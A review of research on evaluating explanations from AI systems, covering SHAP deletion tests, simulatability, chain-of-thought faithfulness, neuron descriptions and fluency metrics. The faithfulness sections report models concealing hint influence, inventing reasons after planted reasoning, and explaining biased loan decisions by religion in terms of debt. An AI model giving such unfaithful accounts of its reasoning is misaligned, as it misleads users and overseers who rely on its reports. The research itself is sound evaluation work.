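The main objection to these tests is that deletion creates unnatural inputs. A loan application has to include an amount, so a program that deletes the amount must put something in its place, and the model may behave erratically on inputs unlike those it learned from. El Kacemi and colleagues replaced words in court cases with a blank marker and warn that the resulting probabilities may be unreliable. For their baseline model, sufficiency was 0.129 when they kept 1% of the text and 0.128 when they kept 10%. If the prediction depended on the kept words, keeping ten times as many should have brought the output noticeably closer to the original. The model may have responded mainly to the blanks.

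Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. If a narrative implies that a shorter loan would have lowered an applicant's risk, a lender can rerun the model with terms of 12, 18 and 24 months and keep her other details the same. This checks the text against the model without relying on the scores, and it uses applications she could really have made.

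### SHAP and language models on teaching transcripts

If SHAP is imperfect, a language model might be better at identifying the important evidence. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, compared the two approaches on transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons, in which experts had rated the quality of teachers' feedback from 1 to 7. They trained eight smaller models to predict the ratings and used SHAP to score each sentence's contribution. They also prompted nine larger language models to rate the transcripts and, separately, to give "rationales" consisting only of the numbers of the ten most influential sentences.

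The researchers then deleted the chosen sentences one at a time and had the same model rate the transcript again. For six of the models, they also deleted random sentences of similar length. The figures are the average drop in rating per deleted sentence, over 1,230 transcript segments.

| Model giving the rating | Sentences chosen by | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
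| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Qwen3 235B | the model itself | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the model itself | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | the model itself | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

Across all 17 models, deleting the sentences selected by SHAP lowered ratings by an average of about 0.018, compared with 0.017 for the language models' own choices. Both approaches beat random deletion. These averages don't support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful. They also combine rises and falls, so a sentence whose removal raises one rating cancels out a sentence whose removal lowers another, and a method that finds influential sentences of both kinds could still average close to zero.

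For SHAP, the order of the changes is better evidence. For BERT large, the first deletion lowered the rating by 0.080 and the tenth by 0.014, as expected from a good ranking. For Qwen3 235B, the first deletion lowered it by 0.031 and the tenth by 0.141, although the tenth sentence deleted should have mattered least.

Bueno and colleagues also tested both sets of sentences on the same trained models, and the sentences SHAP selected changed the ratings much more. But SHAP had the advantage of access to those models, while the language models were given only the transcript and a rating. The prompt also described that rating as an expert's, although a model had produced it. The language models' task was therefore to find evidence for an expert's judgement rather than to report what had influenced their own.

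The two approaches selected very different sentences as evidence. On average, their lists shared one to two sentences out of ten, an overlap of 0.085 when measured as shared sentences divided by all sentences on either list. The correlation between their rankings was 0.062. The study has no human judgements of which sentences mattered, so it can't establish which list would be more useful to a teacher.

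The trained models had also learned little about teaching. The most accurate was off by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every lesson the median rating. Sentences that only SHAP selected include "635." and "Why don't we count on the 9th?". They may well have affected the model's rating, but a teacher could learn almost nothing from them about how to give better feedback.

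## Explanations of language models

The language models that rated the teaching transcripts gave their reasons as sentence numbers, so the researchers could delete those sentences and repeat the rating. Chatbot users get prose instead. If a language model itself screens loan applications and rejects one, it can write a paragraph of reasons, but there is no SHAP table to check the paragraph against.

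### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Suppose a language model reads a patient's profile, answers that he probably has heart disease, and gives his age as the main reason. Anyone who believes this explanation would expect the model to answer differently for a much younger patient with the same test results. If the answer stays the same, that is evidence against the explanation.

Prediction tests score a model's explanation by how much it helps an observer predict the model's answers. The observer, either a person or a language model, sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer a slightly changed question, both with and without the explanation. If the explanation describes how the model decides, it should make the predictions more accurate.

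Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Their seven datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff departures, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Every question had two possible answers. They paired each question with another real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, but built the pairs of moral dilemmas separately. In some earlier tests, researchers had instead inserted random words or had a language model invent the changes, which can produce nonsensical cases. Mayne and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs per dataset and used five language models as observers, four of which were among the 18 tested.

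Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the net share of the observers' errors that the explanations remove:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. This gain of about 10.3 points is 36% of the 28.8 points possible. The table gives results for five of the models. Its last column shows the share of cases that Mayne and colleagues call "highly misleading", in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

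| Model explained | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped observers for all 18 models, but even the best left almost two thirds of the observers' errors in place. Within the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose with every increase in model size. The proprietary models showed no such trend. The highest gain (36.5%) was for Gemma 3 4B, a small model.

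The subject mattered more, with an average gain of 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so observers would have done better without its explanations. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

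That example suggests an unstated preference about sex, but most of the misleading explanations don't fit this pattern. Changing a person's sex, race or age in the income data did not make a misleading explanation more likely. In the breast cancer data, changing radiation therapy raised the risk most, making a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting task-relevant reasoning into words. The "highly misleading" share may overstate the explanations' effect, because the observers might have failed on some of these cases without any explanation.

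An observer also cannot fully predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. To measure this limit, the researchers ran Qwen 3 32B repeatedly and calculated the gain for an observer who always knew its most likely answer. That gain was 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% measured, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

### How much of the gain is self-knowledge

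A better prediction doesn't prove that the model reported its own reasoning, because an explanation also contains general information about the subject that any competent writer could supply. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain, own explanation | Gain, another family's explanation |
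|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation was better than one written by another model, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations by other models, which had no access to the model being explained, still achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. Models trained on similar text probably weigh age or cholesterol in similar ways, so one model's reasons often fit another. If observers without an explanation are right about 72% of the time, a model's own explanation gives them roughly one more correct prediction in a hundred than another model's does.

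Some of the gain also arises because the observers predicted too many changes in the answer when they had no explanation. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. A text that only made the original answer sound firm could have caused some of this drop. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest observer, made this mistake less often even without explanations, and they raised its accuracy by only 4.8 points, compared with 11.9 for Qwen3-32B.

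The test conditions were also favourable, since the models had no obvious reason to misreport their reasoning and the questions were short profiles with two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average gain can't provide the assurance that safety-critical uses may need.

### Precision and generality

An earlier version of the test separates two qualities that roughly correspond to soundness and completeness. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had a language model write new questions that an explanation might help to answer. For each question, people then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied.

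precision = (questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer) / (questions with an implied answer)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of questions with an implied answer)

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". The explanation implies that the model will also say penguins can fly. Precision measures how often the model gives the answers its explanation implies, so if the explanation implies answers to four new questions and the model gives three of them, precision is 75%. The claim about birds is false, but that doesn't affect precision. A true explanation can also fail to match the model's other answers. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, explaining that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

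Generality is the variety of the questions that an explanation helps with. For two questions, it can be measured as one minus their similarity, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word of three, so their similarity is 0.33 and their generality is 0.67. Generality corresponds only loosely to completeness, since an explanation can apply to very varied questions and still omit the factor that decided most of the answers.

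On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It was 85% to 93% when the models chose the better of two replies to a user. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could have predicted the answers without the explanations, so the later researchers added that comparison. To check that the measure responds to bad explanations, Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

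Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, or 0.021 for ranks). The raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at about 0.38, so disagreement among raters can't explain a correlation so close to zero. Chen and colleagues infer that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more informative about the model. The comparison covered four explanations per question, all from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether plausibility would separate good explanations from very bad ones.

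*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends both measures to free text. Because a summary can take many forms, the observer infers a set of possible outputs, and precision depends on whether the model's actual output falls within that set.

People may gain less from explanations than language-model observers do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to changed questions. With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance.

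The result depended on how the questions were changed. People gained 6 points when the new question added background facts, and lost 2 when GPT-3.5 had written it. One volunteer's explanation of a wrong guess shows how a persuasive text can mislead. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, so the volunteer expected it to judge police work dangerous.

In the same study, explanations improved a weaker language-model judge's predictions by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. These gains are probably inflated. On one type of question, the weaker judge started at 40.5%, worse than tossing a coin, presumably because it could abstain and the scoring counted abstentions as errors. An explanation that only led it to guess would then have raised its score.

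A checker can also ask the model what would change its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited an input so that their own prediction would flip, and the researchers ran the edited version to check. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But an edit can flip an answer without revealing why the model gave the original one. Adding a bankruptcy to a successful loan application would probably lead to a refusal, yet the absence of a bankruptcy may have had little to do with the approval. The study therefore also measured how close each edit stayed to the original text and whether it changed the parts that people consider important.

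### Influences that go unmentioned

Other studies add something to the prompt that may influence the model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers but were not mentioned in their chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a similar test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

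*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this test to 12 open-weight models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its chain of thought depended on the hint. Claude judged that it did in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation.

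Models acknowledged some types of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was attributed to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% when it was a false statement that the model had chosen the hinted answer before.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers word the hint and define an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's, and Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints. The rate for the professor hint was 53.9% under the stricter method but 97.3% under a second one, which accepted any text containing certain keywords and sent only the rest to a panel of judges. A text can mention the professor's view and then argue for the answer on other grounds, which only the stricter method counts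 as an omission.

Users often see only the final answer, and final answers mentioned the hint much less often than chains of thought did. By a rough keyword count, 28.6% of final answers mentioned it, compared with 87.5% of chains of thought. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.0% and 93.0%. Young sees this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt required exactly one answer without requiring reasons, so a short reply had little room to mention the hint.

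Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did ask for reasons. They had three models list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the model's own chain of thought telling it to avoid Einstein. The reason given was either hateful (he was human, and the writer hated humans) or mild (pseudoscientists had misused his name). Across 50 such requests, the expected item had appeared in over 99% of lists. After the insertion, it appeared in 7% to 44%. The researchers then asked why it was missing. These are the shares of replies that gave the inserted reason:

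| Model | Hateful reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Most of the other replies gave an invented reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The low figures for hateful reasons are hard to explain away, but some of the others may be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the question only when the item was missing, yet they report 30,000 replies, the same as the number of lists with an inserted sentence. If they asked about every list, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain why an item was missing when it was there. With a mild reason, 43.6% of its lists still contained the item, so its 35.3% would rise to about 63% if only the lists that omitted the item were counted.

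Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions, such as when a model answers yes to two questions whose answers can't both be yes and justifies each answer with a different argument. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues searched for unmentioned influences on loan, hiring and university admission decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). They had a language model suggest factors that might matter, wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and ran both through seven models. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the two versions received different decisions.

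Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and refused another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its explanations never mentioned religion. They described the same ratio of debt to income as outweighed by other strengths in the approved application and as a decisive problem in the refused one. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Other unmentioned factors shifted decisions by 1.5 to 6 points, including sex (in favour of women), ethnicity (in favour of minorities) and the formality of the writing. There are probably more such factors, because the search used strict statistical thresholds and could only test factors that a language model had proposed.

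### How both results can hold

Self-explanations can improve predictions on average and still omit real influences, because most of the influences in these studies change the decision in only a few cases. Suppose an observer reads Claude Sonnet 4's explanation that it weighed an applicant's debt against her income. The observer would then predict the same decision if only her religion were different, and would usually be right. The observer would be wrong about the few applicants whose religion did change the decision, who have the most reason to want a true explanation.

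The two kinds of test are also scored on different cases. Mayne and colleagues averaged over ordinary pairs of questions, including all those where the obvious factors determined the answer. Young counted only the cases where a hint had changed the answer, about a third of the runs with a worded hint. Models failed to acknowledge the hint in 30% of these cases, or about 10% of all runs with a worded hint.

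Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with untrue ones. A model's computation is spread over billions of parameters, so any short explanation must leave something out, but the reasons it includes may still have affected the model's answer.

They support this with a mediation test, which separates the effect of the hint itself from the effect of the reasoning it produced. The model receives the original question without the hint, but with the chain of thought that it wrote when the hint was present:

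indirect effect = p(hinted answer, given reasoning written with the hint) − p(hinted answer, given reasoning written without it)

For three small models on three sets of questions, this effect was reliably different from zero under a professor hint, even when the reasoning did not mention the professor. The chain of thought therefore did more than justify an answer that was already fixed. In a deletion test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with three dots, which also changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings.

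Their other argument is weaker. They generated 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance was close to 90% with 16 responses, and they take the rise as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than untrue. But the chance rises with k whenever any response mentions the hint. If only one response in ten mentions it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. A loan applicant receives one explanation, which in this example would omit the hint nine times out of ten. Extra responses also made little difference for the small models when the hint came as hidden metadata or as marks beside the answers.

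The distinction between soundness and completeness is useful, but how it applies depends on what the explanation claims. Suppose a model refuses a woman a loan partly because of her religion. The explanation "Her debt was high for her income" may be true but is incomplete. "I refused the loan because her debt was too high" is false if the model would have approved an applicant of another religion with the same debt. Models' explanations of their own decisions often take the second form, so leaving out a decisive influence can make them unsound as well as incomplete.

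### Descriptions of neurons and features

Language models also write explanations of the parts inside a model, such as neurons. A neuron is a unit in the network that produces a number for each piece of text it processes, and it fires when that number is high. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature ideally stands for one concept, which then has to be identified.

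*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) outlines the standard procedure for writing and testing descriptions of a model's units, which Bills and colleagues first proposed for neurons. A program collects texts on which a unit fires, and a language model reads them and writes a description, such as "names of months". A second language model then uses the description to predict where the unit will fire in new texts. This is another prediction test, but the prediction is about one part of the model instead of the model's answer.

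Precision and recall measure two ways a description of a unit can be wrong. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that make the unit fire. Recall is the share of texts making the unit fire that fit the description. If the description is "names of months", precision is lower when the unit fails to fire on some texts that name months, and recall is lower when it fires on texts that don't.

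| Sentence | Fits the description | Unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| The lease starts in March. | yes | yes |
| Snow fell for most of January. | yes | yes |
| We fly home in August. | yes | no |
| The garden looks best in spring. | no | yes |
| They closed the road last winter. | no | yes |
| The bank refused the loan. | no | no |

The unit fires on two of the three sentences that fit the description, so precision is 67%. Of the four sentences it fires on, two fit, so recall is 50%. Precision resembles soundness, and recall resembles completeness. Changing the description to "months and seasons" would raise precision to 80% and recall to 100%.

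The choice of test sentences can decide the result in advance. If the checker uses only sentences on which the unit fires, no description can have a precision below 100%, and even "any English sentence" would have perfect precision and recall. If the checker uses only sentences written to fit the description, recall is always 100%, and nobody would discover that the unit also responds to seasons.

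*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied both measures to descriptions written by GPT-4 in the work of Bills and colleagues. The researchers sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in the original evaluation, and built two sets of test sentences for each. They combined precision and recall into the F1 score, which in the example above is 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50), or 0.57. For comparison, they also tested descriptions paired with neurons at random. Even the high-scoring descriptions contained many errors about when the neuron fired.

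### Which scores to trust

Researchers have since proposed many other scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings 19 evaluation methods into one mathematical framework and tests their metrics with two checks. A good metric should give a lower score when a description covers too few cases (missing labels) and when it covers too many (extra labels), but most of the commonly used metrics fail at least one check.

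The example shows why a single measure is not enough. If the description covered only a random half of the texts it covers now, its precision would stay the same on average, but it would miss more of the unit's activity. If it also covered unrelated texts, its recall would not fall. Accuracy can also mislead, because most features rarely fire. If a feature fires on one text in 1,000, a description that fits no text is right 99.9% of the time.

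Some newer systems train a language model to write descriptions from a feature's direction in the network, without reading example texts. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests such descriptions on features not used in training. One of its scores depends on whether a language model can use the description to write texts that make the feature fire. This checks precision directly and requires running the model that contains the feature. But a description that is too narrow can still score well. For a feature that fires on months and seasons, "January" would score as well as "months and seasons", or better, since every text written from it might make the feature fire.

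Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the procedure. It tests the effects of limiting descriptions to ten words instead of one or two sentences, replacing the language model that writes them, and paraphrasing them without changing their meaning. A fair score should hardly change when a description is paraphrased. The scores of two published systems are therefore hard to compare unless the same procedure produced both.

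*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) scores its descriptions by their agreement with a filtered set of existing ones, but acknowledges that agreement doesn't establish correctness. For example, if the existing description of a feature is "names of months" and the feature also responds to seasons, a new description that matches the old one gets the highest score even though it also omits seasons.

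## Fluency: whether the text reads well

An explanation for a loan applicant needs whole sentences that follow from one another. How well an explanation reads matters little when it describes a neuron, since the description can be three words long. Researchers often score this quality as fluency, but they don't agree on what the word means.

### Four meanings of fluency

Cedro and Martens print a plain list of the German Credit applicant's features beside their connected narrative. One sentence of the list, for example, ranks her age of 22 second in importance and gives its SHAP value, −0.12. The list counts as fluent by some measures but not by others.

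| Meaning of fluency | How researchers measure it | How the list would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds like a human peer | people grade it from 0 to 2 | badly, because it only repeats names and values |
| Matches sample texts | a grader scores it from 0 to 4 | well if the samples are similar lists |
| Is predictable to a language model | perplexity | very well |
| Reads as a connected story | several formulas | worse than the narrative |

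In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek and colleagues used the first meaning. They gave a narrative 2 if it sounded like a peer with good language skills, 1 if it was somewhat natural, and 0 if it was confusingly worded or repeated the feature names and values without any flow. Over 90 narratives each, GPT-3.5 scored 73 points (an average of 0.811) and GPT-4 scored 70 (0.778). Their soundness totals were 109 and 161, so anyone choosing by fluency alone would have had no reason to pick GPT-4, the much more accurate model. The researchers graded the texts themselves, and they note that such a subjective measure needs several judges.

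Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automatically compare narratives written by language models with narratives written by people. They turn each narrative into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and measure how close the embeddings are. Reversing the direction of one feature's effect changes only a word or two, so this comparison would probably miss it.

In *Explingo*, Zytek and colleagues planned to derive a general standard of naturalness from crowdsourced narratives about many datasets. They dropped the plan after discussions with users of machine learning, because the preferred style was highly subjective and depended on the application. They illustrate this with a precise account of a house, which gives its size as 1,203 square feet and the effect as $10,203, and a casual account of the same house, which mentions a "large size" and "about $10,200".

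Users of *Explingo* therefore write a few sample narratives, and a grader scores how closely each new text matches the style of the samples. This works for a company that knows what style it wants. But a top score means only that the text reads like the samples, even if they are clumsy, and scores from applications with different samples are not comparable.

Two of these meanings can conflict. When Cedro and Martens ran Explingo with its original samples, which are long single sentences, GPT-4.1 largely copied the format. Explingo's own fluency measure gives higher scores for this copying, but the same output tied for last in Cedro and Martens's comparison of narrative quality.

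### Perplexity and its preference for repetition

Perplexity is calculated from the probability a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the text, given the tokens before it, and requires no judges or samples.

H = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = exp(H)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are their probabilities. If a text has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as if each token were drawn from four equally likely options.

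Researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. By that standard, the list about the German Credit applicant is more fluent than the narrative, with a perplexity of 4.65 against 15.10, measured with the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The list has lower perplexity because it is repetitive. Its opening sentence alone has a perplexity of 491, but after a few sentences with the same pattern, the next one is easy to predict.

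To correct for this, Cedro and Martens propose the Fluency-Diversity Rate:

Fluency-Diversity Rate = D² / ln(perplexity)

D is the number of different two-word sequences in the text divided by the total number of two-word sequences, so repetition lowers it. A higher rate is better. D is 0.92 for the narrative and 0.62 for the list, which gives these results:

- narrative: 0.92² / ln(15.10) = 0.31
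- list: 0.62² / ln(4.65) = 0.25

The narrative scores higher than the list only because the formula squares D. Without the square, the list would score 0.40 and the narrative 0.34. Cedro and Martens square D to penalize repetition more heavily, which is a reasonable aim, but they did not check the formula against readers' judgements.

### Measuring whether a text is a story

The Fluency-Diversity Rate is one of seven measures that Cedro and Martens propose for narrativity, the extent to which a text reads as a connected story. Another depends on shuffling the sentences, which should make a story harder to predict but affect a list less.

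Continuous Structure Rate = (perplexity after shuffling − perplexity before) / perplexity before

Shuffling raised the narrative's perplexity by 52%, from 15.10 to 22.89, and the list's by 40%, from 4.65 to 6.49. The gap is modest, perhaps because the list numbers its features and so also has an order. In the averages for two of the six datasets, shuffling affected a template list slightly more than it affected the stories from XAIstories.

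The other five measures start from a number r, between 0 and 1, that describes how quickly perplexity falls with each added sentence. A lower r means a faster fall. Each measure divides r by the square of some property of the text, such as the share of words that are verbs. More verbs, more varied words or more connectives therefore improve the score.

### The circular text

Cedro and Martens wrote a meaningless text to show that such a text can easily score well on older measures. It contains statements such as "the score reflects the value, so the result is the outcome" and gives no facts about any applicant. Yet it has a slightly higher D than their narrative (0.94 against 0.92) and larger shares of verbs (19% against 10%) and connectives (13% against 10%). Its vocabulary is somewhat less varied, and its perplexity is only a little higher, at 17.37.

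They present this as a reason to adopt the seven new measures but don't report how the circular text scores on any of them. Their published figures are enough to calculate one of those scores and put a limit on another.

| Measure | Better if | Narrative | List | Circular text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D² / ln(perplexity) | higher | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| relative rise in perplexity after shuffling | higher | 0.52 | 0.40 | not reported |
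| r / D² | lower | 0.18 | 0.33 | not reported |
| r / (share of connectives)² | lower | 16.55 | 25.10 | not reported |
| r / (share of causal markers)² | lower | 222.57 | undefined | below 84 |
| r / (share of different words)² | lower | 0.37 | 0.80 | not reported |
| r / (share of verbs)² | lower | 13.87 | 17.58 | not reported |

The circular text ties with the narrative on the Fluency-Diversity Rate and scores much better on the measure of cause and effect, where lower is better. Cedro and Martens count 19 causal markers, including "because", "therefore" and "as a result". The circular text has seven of them in 64 words, or 11%. Since r can't exceed 1, its score can't be higher than 1 / 0.109², or about 84. The narrative has three in about 117 words and scores 222.57. The new measures may still detect the circular text in another way, such as through shuffling, but this is untested.

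The main benchmark also gives the measures less support than Cedro and Martens claim. They compared seven ways of writing explanations on six datasets and concluded that the new measures separate templates from stories more reliably than the old ones. But much of the separation comes from missing scores. TalkToModel and the original Explingo write a single sentence, so six of the seven measures can't be calculated for them, and the ranking puts a missing score last.

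A fairer comparison uses the template that Cedro and Martens split into several sentences. This template did significantly worse than only two of the four methods in which GPT-4.1 wrote several sentences, and on only one of the seven measures, the Fluency-Diversity Rate. With just six datasets, the test can detect only large differences. But on German Credit, the template scored better than XAIstories on four of the seven measures.

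The benchmark doesn't show that their storytelling rules work, either. Adding the rules to XAIstories, or to the version of Explingo without samples, made no significant difference on any measure. The gain they report for Explingo on one measure comes from comparing several sentences with the original single sentence, which had no score on that measure.

### When style improves and accuracy falls

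A text can be fluent and false, so a more useful question is whether efforts to improve the style make the errors worse. The main experiment in *Explingo* bears on this. Zytek and colleagues had GPT-4o turn 169 SHAP explanations into narratives under 13 prompt settings, 2,197 narratives in all. Three settings contained no sample narratives. The other ten contained up to five hand-written samples and up to five more that the system had generated and that its grader had approved. These are the average grades out of 4 for some of the settings:

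| Samples in the prompt | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (basic prompt) | 2.47 | 4.00 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.64 | 3.11 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 generated | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| 5 hand-written, 1 generated | 3.93 | 3.29 |

Accuracy is a yes-or-no grade multiplied by four, so a score of 3.29 means about 82% of narratives passed. Zytek and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because samples make the prompt more complex and may contain errors. Most of the loss came with the first hand-written sample. Adding four more hand-written samples and a generated one raised fluency further without changing accuracy.

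Both columns need some caution. The hand-written samples in the prompts came from the same small collection that the grader used to judge fluency, so a language model that copied their style was almost bound to score higher on fluency. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from grading errors. The PDF narratives, one of nine sets, all got zero in the two best settings, possibly by mistake. If they also got zero in the other settings with samples, that alone would have lowered the average from 4.00 to 3.56, more than half of the fall to 3.29. Zytek and colleagues also found a correct narrative about a poisonous mushroom that the grader had marked as false.

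The setting with one hand-written and three generated samples seems to give good style with little loss of accuracy, but its accuracy grade of 3.80 is doubtful. Zytek and colleagues also publish accuracy grades for each of the nine sets, combined over this setting and a similar one that also averaged 3.80, and the mean of those nine grades is only 3.21. The 3.80 average may leave out some of the harder sets.

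Zytek and colleagues also tried Mistral-7B, a much smaller language model, with three samples. It scored 3.91 for fluency and 0.98 for accuracy, while GPT-4o with three hand-written samples scored 3.69 and 3.11. The researchers don't state which scale they used for the 0.98. If it was the four-point scale used elsewhere in the paper, only about a quarter of Mistral-7B's narratives were accurate, and this would be the clearest case of a model that had learned the style without the content. On the unscaled accuracy grade, which runs from 0 to 1, 0.98 would be nearly perfect. The researchers describe the score as lower than GPT-4o's and blame misread explanations, which fits the four-point scale.

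### An editor for coherence

More recent evidence comes from He and Martens, who tested what happens when one language model edits for style while others correct the facts. They use "coherence" as an umbrella term for grammar, flow and logical order. To the corrections from the SHAP table described earlier, they added advice from a "coherence agent", a language model whose only job is to make the text read better. These are the numbers of narratives, out of 100, that contained errors after two revisions, compared with about 30 at the start:

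| Language model | Corrections only | With coherence advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 28 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 8 | 47 |

For every model, the coherence advice cancelled most of the benefit of the corrections, and with Mistral Medium 3.1 the narratives ended up worse than they began. The same thing happened when five language models voted on which claims each narrative contained, so one unreliable extractor can't be the cause.

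Adding the coherence agent mainly made the order of importance less accurate. With Mistral Medium 3.1, rank accuracy fell from 97.5% without the agent to 74.8% with it, while sign accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 97.7%. The agent's advice for one German Credit narrative shows why. The text described a favourable feature, then an unfavourable one, then another favourable one, following the order in the SHAP table. The agent labelled this disjointed and recommended putting all the favourable features together.

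Grouping features by direction, as recommended, is a sensible way to explain a decision, and a narrative that does so can still state which feature mattered most. It becomes an error if readers or the extractor take the order of mention as the order of importance. The comparison is also flawed because, without the coherence agent, the system stopped revising a narrative once it was free of errors, whereas with the agent every narrative went through both revisions. Some of the new errors may therefore come from needless rewriting rather than the advice itself.

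Some of the coherence agent's advice made the texts more accurate. In one narrative, the "most influential" factor had "slightly" raised a student's chances, and the agent recommended deleting "slightly". In another, it replaced a "However" that joined two features whose effects went in the same direction.

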